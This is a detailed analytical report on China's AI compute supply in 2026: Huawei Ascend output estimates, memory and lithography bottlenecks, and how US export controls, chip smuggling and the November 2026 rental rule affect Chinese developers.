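Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to the central estimate in a model Epoch AI published in September. On paper those chips equal 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the compute Nvidia will ship that year. Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the AI compute that Chinese firms produce, so the national total is probably about 1.1 million H100e, far less than China could finance and power.

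### How analysts estimate output

Huawei and its suppliers keep most of their AI chip production figures secret, so outside analysts estimate them from the supply of parts. A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is the yield. Analysts multiply the number of wafers by the dies per wafer and by the yield to get the number of usable dies.

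A finished Ascend chip has two processor dies and several blocks of memory, mounted on a base that connects them. Assembling these parts is called packaging. Analysts calculate how many chips could be made from the supply of each part, and the scarcest part sets the total. They then subtract the chips spoiled in packaging and multiply by the performance of each chip to get total computing power.

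Epoch AI's model starts with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because it is the scarcest part. The version of the Ascend 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 has four stacks of eight memory dies. Making 240,000 of these chips takes 960,000 stacks, or about 7.7 million working memory dies, even if none are lost in packaging. A new memory wafer also takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will reach its planned HBM capacity only at the end of the year. Allowing for both delays cuts the model's estimate of 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

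### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
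| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The H100e figures for individual chips come from applying Epoch AI's conversion method to its chip counts. Because of rounding, they add up to slightly less than the published total.

Half of the chips don't use HBM, so the HBM shortage doesn't limit them. The 950PR probably uses something close to the cheap, slow memory in phones. That is good enough for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, but poor for writing the answer, which requires the chip to fetch the whole model from memory repeatedly. Chips with Chinese HBM make up only 16% of the total. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign parts for the 910C to run out during 2026, so Huawei will have to replace more than a third of its compute to avoid a decline.

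Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. That is four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Nvidia's total computing power output will be about 25 times Huawei's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

Several of the model's inputs are guesses. The figure for the 950PR comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but half of Epoch AI's total came from Huawei's reported plans. The stockpile estimate assumes that Huawei received 80% of about 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled supply from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the result highly speculative.

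H100e counts only peak speed, which can also mislead. According to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), the 910C has 76% of the H100's rated speed but reached about 60% of its performance in tests by DeepSeek. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory speed. If we count only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2026 output is about 0.5% of Nvidia's by calculating speed and 1.4% by the rate at which memory can feed the processors. The memory measure may be more useful for a company that mostly serves chatbots.

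### Lower and higher estimates

Erich Grunewald, who studies AI policy, forecast much lower domestic production. He expected China to acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips from all sources in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000, and domestically made Ascends to supply about a quarter of that. A B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed, so his figure for those Ascends is roughly 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's total. The 950PR could account for more than half of the difference. Grunewald and Epoch AI both attribute the shortfall in Chinese production to HBM.

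More favourable assessments tend to focus on processors or market share. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a scenario in which foundries such as SMIC double their wafer output and Huawei uses advanced packaging to make up for older manufacturing methods. That would help with processors but would not ease the memory shortage.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports. He may well be right, but because Nvidia had largely lost that market, Huawei could take the lead without making many more chips. Analysts' forecasts that Chinese suppliers will win 90% of the home market also don't show how much chip production will grow.

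### Output to 2030

| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100e | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

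Epoch AI includes the smuggling scenario to show how large the gap is. The scenario would require more than $40 billion of illicit memory in one year, which Epoch AI considers implausible. The 2028 estimate based on Chinese HBM is uncertain, but Nvidia stays more than 20 times ahead even at the extremes of the confidence intervals. The estimate also slightly understates Huawei's output because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which need no HBM. Huawei's published roadmap has no such chips after the 950 series, but the company could bring them back if HBM stayed scarce.

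The jump between 2028 and 2030 depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that China's memory factories will process 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, with 30% of them going to HBM. The second is that each gigabyte of memory will support about three times as much computing as in Huawei's 2028 chips. Some analysts expect 1.4 million wafers a month instead. Scaling the result down proportionally gives about 8 to 13 million H100e, which would still be comparable to the industry ministry's target for the country's entire AI capacity in 2030.

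Huawei trails Nvidia in total computing power mainly because of a memory shortage in 2026, but by 2028 its weaker processors matter almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can offer Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much memory and its chips do nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so its overall advantage is about 100 times. Building memory factories would therefore help Huawei a great deal for two or three years, after which its weaker processors would limit the benefit.

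### Lithography machines

China is weak in processors mainly because of lithography. The most advanced lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints fine details by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and creates more chances for error.

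SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain in the 5 to 7 nanometre class until at least 2030, with TSMC's chips about twice as dense throughout.

China can quickly expand the kinds of chip production it already has by spending more. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production.

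By a rough calculation, SMIC would need 60,000 wafers, or one month of its 2026 capacity, to supply 1.5 million Ascend 950 chips. Each chip has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and a wafer has room for around 140 dies. If 35% worked, each wafer would yield about 50 good dies. Phone processors and other products also need those production lines, and some lines may not be able to run the newest process. Even so, AI processors would have to be several times harder to make than this estimate assumes before they replaced memory as the limit.

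Chinese-made DUV machines are coming more slowly. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that a manufacturer began producing immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, in 2026. In October Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said he had not yet heard of a Chinese DUV machine announced some years ago being used in mass production. Both statements can be true, since a chip factory may test a new machine for a long time before relying on it.

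China's own EUV machines are unlikely to increase its chip output before 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a full prototype that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. It produces a little over 15 watts, while ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026). A weak source exposes wafers slowly, so a machine using one can process very few an hour.

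Langdao Silex hopes to sell its light source within three to five years. The experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. They think such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. They work in South Korea, whose chip industry competes with China's, but the gap in power is large enough to make their caution reasonable. A better light source alone would not be enough, because a usable machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer with almost no error.

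### Yield and die size

A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield, or share of dies that work, drops exponentially as the area grows. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

Huawei probably accepted a weaker processor in its newest chip, the 950, so that it could make more of them. The 950 has a lower rated speed at 16-bit precision than the 910C, but its dies are smaller, and smaller dies have higher yields. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would be usable, against 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies, roughly the size of the two in the 910C. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

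Blablová and Rahman cited reports in 2025 that SMIC's 7-nanometre yields were below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. The state can pay for the wasted silicon immediately, but raising the yield takes longer because engineers have to find each cause of failure, and they learn mostly by running many wafers. SMIC has capacity to spare for Ascend, so its poor yields mainly make processors more expensive. Poor yields in memory directly reduce the number of AI chips.

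### High-bandwidth memory

No Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume in late November 2026 (Downing, 2026, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*). CXMT had been making small quantities of HBM3E, a type that entered volume production abroad in 2024, since the summer. In October it planned to start limited production within two months, according to a Reuters story cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output worked, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. Reaching SK Hynix's yield would nearly triple the usable memory CXMT gets from the same wafers.

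CXMT's product also performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one generation behind in HBM and says CXMT is already shipping equivalents of HBM3E. The claim about shipments is too generous if it means mass production, but the gap in design looks much smaller than the gap in volume. Prices suggest the shortage is real. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

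Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM and has not named the manufacturer. Epoch AI's estimate is too low if a Chinese factory is making more HBM than outsiders know. The memory may instead have come from abroad, in which case it is little evidence of what China can make.

A government order could fairly quickly change how CXMT uses its factories. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that HBM will take only about 30,000 of the company's 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, and the prospectus for its share sale does not mention HBM. CXMT has good commercial reasons to favor ordinary memory, which gives more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and earns higher margins. A worldwide shortage lifted the company's operating margin to 70% in early 2026.

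State investors own more than 30% of CXMT, and Wang and colleagues already allow for government pressure in their forecast of 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Moving more production from ordinary memory to HBM would cost CXMT profits and leave Chinese phone and computer makers short of memory. It would also take at least five months to produce any extra AI chips, and longer if the factory had to install more stacking equipment.

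Learning to stack the memory is harder. CXMT has to thin its dies and bond eight or twelve of them into a stack without cracking or warping any. Wang and colleagues estimated in June that 35% of its HBM3 dies worked and that 70% of the stacks survived assembly, for a combined yield of about 25%. Taller stacks fail more often because one bad layer can ruin the rest.

CXMT's history gives some idea of how long state investment takes to produce a profitable memory maker. The city government of Hefei supplied 80% of CXMT's first 18 billion yuan in 2016, and the company made its first annual profit in 2025, when it still had accumulated losses of about 37 billion yuan. It also licensed patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired experienced engineers from Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. HBM should take CXMT less time because it already makes good ordinary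 memory, but it can no longer buy all the foreign equipment it wants.

### Packaging

State money can probably help fastest in packaging. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls cover few of the machines they need. Sales figures suggest they are already investing. Besi, a Dutch maker of advanced bonding machines, got about 27% of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

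Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, but SMIC's process improves by only about a fifth. Most of the gain therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A bigger package contains more expensive parts, and one failed connection can waste all of them, so the state could subsidize production more easily than it could make it reliable.

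### Software

Huawei's Ascend chips are harder to use than Nvidia's because Huawei's software, CANN, is less refined than CUDA, which Nvidia has improved for more than 15 years. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Software can matter as much as hardware. In one test of identical Nvidia systems, changing the program that ran the model raised output per chip almost fivefold.

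Beijing's rule that state-supported data centres must use Chinese chips gives Huawei more users to find faults, but Huawei still has to fix them. It has opened CANN's code to outside developers and added hardware to its 950 chip that suits programs written in Nvidia's style. Chinese chips already run several popular models for users and are beginning to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Software depends less on foreign suppliers than the other bottlenecks do, so CANN could improve a lot before 2030 if China's best AI companies used it for their most demanding work, but they still tend to choose Nvidia when they can.

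### Larger systems and stacked logic

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by linking more of them together. This takes more electricity, which China has plenty of. In 2025 Huawei said it would meet demand using the manufacturing processes "practically available to the Chinese mainland". Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72.

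The Nvidia and Huawei numbers are for different kinds of network. In Nvidia's system, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei groups its chips into racks of 64, joins 16 racks into a pod, and joins eight pods through another layer of switches, so data crossing the whole system can be delayed by congestion. Good software can keep most exchanges between nearby chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

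Huawei's planned SuperClusters, which link many SuperPoDs, would also use up much of the chip supply. One would have more than 500,000 chips and the next more than a million, according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of the 950DT, the chip version suited to training, in 2026. At that rate, even the smaller SuperCluster would take more than a year and a half of output.

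For the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into the same area without a better lithography machine and shortens some signal paths. Huawei says its 2026 phone processor, the first to use the method, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. The company aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

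AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and produce far more heat. At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes, if Huawei bonded untested dies, about half of the two-layer stacks would work at the size of a phone processor, but only about 1% would work at 800 square millimetres. Testing the dies first would avoid much of that loss, but it wouldn't prevent bonding failures or reduce the heat. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

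At an event in September, Huawei said it was splitting the Ascend 960 into two chips and moving the training version three quarters earlier (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's lead in rated speed per chip to widen to 17.5 times in 2027. If the new chip keeps the specifications Huawei announced in 2025, that lead would fall to about nine times when the chip arrives. But an earlier design does not increase the supply of memory or wafers, and Huawei admitted at the event that supply could not keep up with demand.

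### Forecasts that proved too low

Outside analysts have underestimated Huawei before. Writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited a target of 400,000 Ascend chips for that year and thought actual production might be lower. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. Sanctions had cut Huawei off from TSMC, but it has shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

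CXMT may be another example. In June, Wang and colleagues estimated its HBM3 yield at about 25% and expected HBM3E to be harder to make. By October, its HBM3E yield was reportedly 20% to 30%, although what it called HBM3E may have been closer to HBM3.

Much of the output in 2025 used processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so that year's surprise showed that Huawei was better at acquiring foreign parts than its rivals had thought, more than it showed that Chinese factories could replace those parts. Kirin processors are good evidence that SMIC can make advanced chips by the million, but they are small and need no HBM, and SMIC's capacity is not the constraint on Ascend production.

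Forecasts have also been too optimistic about China. Blablová and Rahman thought Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory speed within a generation if the trend continued, but warned that export controls could prevent this. Huawei's 950DT has half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300 and less than a fifth of Rubin's. If Huawei's output for 2026 is being underestimated by as much as it was for 2025, the company is making twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, or about 8% of Nvidia's output.

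## US export controls and access to foreign chips

About two-thirds of the compute that Chinese AI companies use comes from foreign chips, including chips they rent in other countries. The US government has restricted that supply since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. Each change is a rough natural experiment, because it alters what Chinese buyers can get without altering how much money the Chinese government has. The experiments are messy because the US government often tightened a rule after Chinese companies had found a legal way around it, and because the whole AI chip market was growing very fast at the same time.

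### The rules from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, including Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data slowly enough to fall outside the rule. BIS restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated at only about 15% of the H200's speed but had very fast memory. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. It agreed in July to allow sales, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

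ChinaTalk estimates how many chips China bought legally from the US chipmakers Nvidia and AMD in each period. The yearly rates are calculated from its totals.

| Period | Main chips on sale | Chips bought | H100e | H100e per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 201,000 | 63,000 | 31,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.53 million | 245,000 | 163,000 |

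Legal purchases rose about fivefold after the first round of controls in 2022, because demand for AI was taking off and the replacement chips were nearly as good as the originals. After the second round in 2023, Chinese companies bought more than four times as many chips a year but got about the same amount of compute as before. Worldwide, the compute sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Measured by compute, the 2023 rule worked much better than the 2022 one.

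US export controls also made legal compute expensive. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s worth about 220,000 H100e, or roughly $82,000 per H100e, while an H100 cost about $25,000 at the manufacturer's price. This comparison understates the H20's value for running finished models, a task at which ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100. But a company that wanted to train a model paid about three times as much for the same computing power.

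The effect on AI models is harder to see, partly because it takes time. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. DeepSeek released both models more than a year after BIS restricted those chips. A ban stops new purchases, but companies can keep using the chips they already have, so a good Chinese model may reflect the rules of two years earlier more than the current ones.

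*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed by July 2026. This does not prove that export controls had failed, because RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that Chinese models would catch up on benchmarks while the United States kept a large lead in total compute, which matters more for serving an economy than for a benchmark score. Anthropic, an American developer, blames the narrowing on unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which would also hurt its competitors.

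### Where China's compute has come from

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk sorted the compute available to Chinese companies by source.

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

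The estimate for the largest source is the least certain, because ChinaTalk added up known and reported data centres that Chinese companies use abroad, many in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for those it had missed. The second row overstates China's independence, because many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts.

Later reports suggest that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, which ChinaTalk had doubted because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Chinese internet and AI companies had built or planned overseas training clusters approaching 100,000 chips, mostly Nvidia's B200, according to *With Overseas Foundries Restricted, Who Will Take the Returning Orders?* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer. At 2.5 H100e per B200, that is up to 250,000 H100e, about three times the compute at Huawei's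 Horinger campus.

Epoch AI estimates where chips end up from customs records around the world and estimates of domestic production. It finds that China has received about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 and the United States 72%. Chips are counted where they are installed, so China's share excludes those it rents overseas. ChinaTalk puts the chips inside China at about 9% of the world's stock, close to Epoch AI's figure. Adding the rented chips raises China's share to about 14%.

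Counting chips instead of compute makes China look much stronger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, a ratio of only about three to one. But 1.9 million of the chips projected for China were H20s or a similar model, which have a small fraction of the speed of a leading American chip.

China can keep its share of world compute only if its additions also grow about 2.5-fold a year. Its own chipmakers will add roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, less than 5% of what Nvidia alone will ship. Without importing, renting or smuggling foreign chips, China's share would fall.

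### How much smuggling has added

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owned at the time.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of how much compute was smuggled into China. One starts with indictments and press investigations alleging specific shipments, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false accusations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, although the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100e.

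For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors inside China by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added about a fifth for deals that bypassed the open market. The central estimate was 700,000 H100e, but the range is very wide because reporters had seen some vendors handling a few hundred chips and others thousands. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulations to reach its published figure.

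The agreement between the two methods is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Two alleged cases also account for about 90% of the compute in the list of suspected shipments. As of April, courts had not ruled on most of the allegations, and Epoch AI allows that one of the two large cases may have involved no smuggling.

Trade statistics provide a partial check on the total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from one country in 2024 and 2025, while that country recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole gap consists of AI chips, it represents perhaps 140,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's cases. A total in the low hundreds of thousands is therefore plausible even without the disputed allegations, but the trade data are little help in estimating the upper end of the range.

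The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, not far below Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. The gap is wider in H100 equivalents (H100e), mostly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer models.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, though the world market grew nearly as fast. The temporary H20 ban probably contributed, since reporters found a busy trade in restricted chips while it lasted. Buyers also had a financial reason to choose smuggled chips, because even at twice the manufacturer's price, an H100 cost less per unit of computing speed than a legal H20. The tighter rules therefore seem to have pushed some demand into illegal channels, though the illegal supply was smaller and less reliable, and Nvidia would not repair the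 chips.

### The rules of 2026

On 15 January 2026, BIS loosened its controls on chips at about the level of the H200 and began reviewing applications to sell them to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes strict conditions. For each chip model, a seller could ship to China and Macau no more than half of what it had shipped to American customers, and it could not delay any American order. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to vet its users, including remote ones. The White House also imposed a 25% tariff on chips in this class, which it linked to taking a quarter of the revenue from sales to China.

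In spring, ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because the orders were still unresolved. The July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales again had also failed to restore them. The effects of loosening controls have therefore been tested much less than the effects of tightening them. Washington can block a sale on its own, but allowing one also requires Beijing's agreement and a buyer willing to meet the conditions.

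On 31 May BIS issued guidance confirming that companies headquartered in China, including their overseas subsidiaries, still needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. The requirement dates from November 2023. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), sellers had become unsure whether it still applied. The Biden administration had moved it into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and four months later BIS had announced that it would not enforce that rule's new provisions. The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips owned by others.

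BIS restricted the remote rental of chips on 16 November with an interim rule that took effect three days later. The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia that had increased concern about Chinese access to chips in Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). BIS (2026) said it aimed to align the rules on remote use with those on physical shipments.

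Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a foreign data centre that provides significant compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. That is less than 1% of the compute at Horinger, so the rule exempts a small business renting a few servers but covers any site large enough to train a leading model. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to adjust, until about mid-February 2027.

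The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The November rule's provisions on foreign foundries affect many more products. Since January 2025, BIS had presumed that any processor made with a 16-nanometre or finer process was a restricted AI chip. A Chinese designer could overcome the presumption by getting a classification from BIS, or by having the foundry or an approved packaging company confirm that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule removes the second option, so without a BIS classification the foundry has to apply for a licence. Chips for phones, cars and fast optical networks can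 have few enough transistors to pass the old test, so the rule now restricts them along with AI processors.

### The first weeks after the November rule

Chinese AI companies reported trouble almost immediately. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but is now aiming for the end of the year, and the release could slip into 2027. Cornelißen reports that losing all overseas compute would stretch the time between Moonshot AI's major models from six months to a year or more, so Kimi K4 could arrive in mid-2027. Overseas Nvidia chips were reportedly decisive in developing Kimi K3. These details come from unnamed insiders.

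Tencent said in November that its next model would take longer to develop, and Alibaba said its cloud growth would slow before recovering in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." It also describes Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers.

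This evidence covers less than three weeks and is weaker than the headlines suggest. A model due in November must have finished most of its training before the rule existed, so the rule can hardly explain all of Z.AI's delay. American companies had also made it harder to distil their models, which Cornelißen lists as a separate cause. Executives have reasons to blame Washington, since a foreign rule is a more comfortable explanation for slow progress than a failed training run, and complaining might win concessions from either government. But Tencent and Alibaba were telling investors bad news about their own businesses, which makes their statements more credible than an anonymous warning.

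The rule's effect on foundries is easier to confirm. According to Reuters, TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered the designers toward 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old. ASR Microelectronics, a Chinese designer of wireless chips, told investors that TSMC was still making those of its chips that had a BIS classification. TSMC has little commercial reason to resist the rule, because China provided only 5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and other customers' demand for advanced chips exceeds its capacity.

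Chinese foundries have little room for the displaced orders. SMIC was using 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter, and Hua Hong, its largest domestic rival, said it could not meet at least half of its orders. An analyst told the Economic Observer that customers had already booked nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. Huawei should remain the largest Chinese supplier, so the shortage mainly affects smaller designers. A designer that secured capacity at SMIC would still need months to adapt a chip made elsewhere, because each foundry has its own design rules.

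### Whether the controls backfire

The case for export controls is that they limit what state money can buy. The $59 billion a year in the NDRC's draft data-centre plan would buy almost 2.4 million H100s at $25,000 each, if all of it were spent on chips. That is more than twice what China's chipmakers will produce in 2026. Without access to such chips, extra money mostly pays for construction, electricity and higher prices for Chinese hardware. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of American policy, because the draft plan reserves at least 80% of the technology for Chinese suppliers.

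CSIS argues that limited access to chips will constrain China more over time. By combining smuggled, modified and domestic chips, China could match the leading 100,000-chip clusters of 2024, and perhaps build clusters several times larger. This approach would fail once a single model needed millions of chips, which CSIS expected around 2030. The largest American site already has the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips, so that point may come sooner than CSIS expected.

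Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes how steady demand in a protected home market lets companies cut costs, pay for research and justify larger factories. The best example so far is Alibaba, whose chief executive said on 19 November that its Qwen team was training its next generation of models on chips from Alibaba's own chip unit, T-Head. A leading developer that learns to train on Chinese chips will find and fix problems that no subsidy could solve, and may not return to Nvidia. The chief executive also expected compute in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, so even a successful switch would not protect Alibaba from the effects of the controls in the meantime.

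Jin and colleagues looked for a wider shift toward technology that foreigners cannot withhold. They counted how often developers copied the code of projects related to large language models, usually to modify it, around the dates of major US policy decisions. Copying rose by 0.143 a week for each Chinese project and 0.012 for each American one. The Chinese increase is much larger, but it amounts to only one extra copy per project every seven weeks. China was also producing many more popular open models in these years, which would raise copying even without export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers turned more toward methods that save compute. If the controls did cause these changes, they made Chinese software more resilient but did not give China more chips.

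Investors' reaction to the November rule is some evidence against the view that controls help Chinese chipmakers. The rule pushed Tencent and Alibaba toward domestic chips, which should have raised the chipmakers' value if they had lacked a protected market. Instead, shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20% on the day the rule took effect, and those of its rival MetaX fell almost 15%. The most likely reason is that the rule also threatened their access to foreign foundries. Chinese designers already had more customers than they could supply because they lacked wafers and memory.

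The critics' case is strongest against a ban on finished chips such as the H20 when it is used alone, because it gives Chinese companies a market and leaves them the means to supply it. A ban on lithography machines, foreign memory or foundry services takes away those means, and Washington has used both kinds of control. Beijing would probably protect its chipmakers to some extent even if Washington lifted every restriction, so the controls may be only partly responsible for the protected market.

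China's share of the compute added worldwide each year would be the clearest test. If protection from foreign competition is building a serious rival, Chinese output should grow faster than the worldwide rate of about 2.5 times a year once new memory factories open. If the controls are holding, China's share should fall, as Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei implies. Sales outside China would also be informative, because buyers there can usually choose Nvidia instead.

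The effect of the rental rule should become clear sooner. Companies that relied most on overseas chips should slow more than those with large stocks at home. If all Chinese developers slow by similar amounts by mid-2027, the cause is probably something other than the rule. If Moonshot still releases a leading model every six months, either enforcement was weak or the company needed less compute than it claimed.

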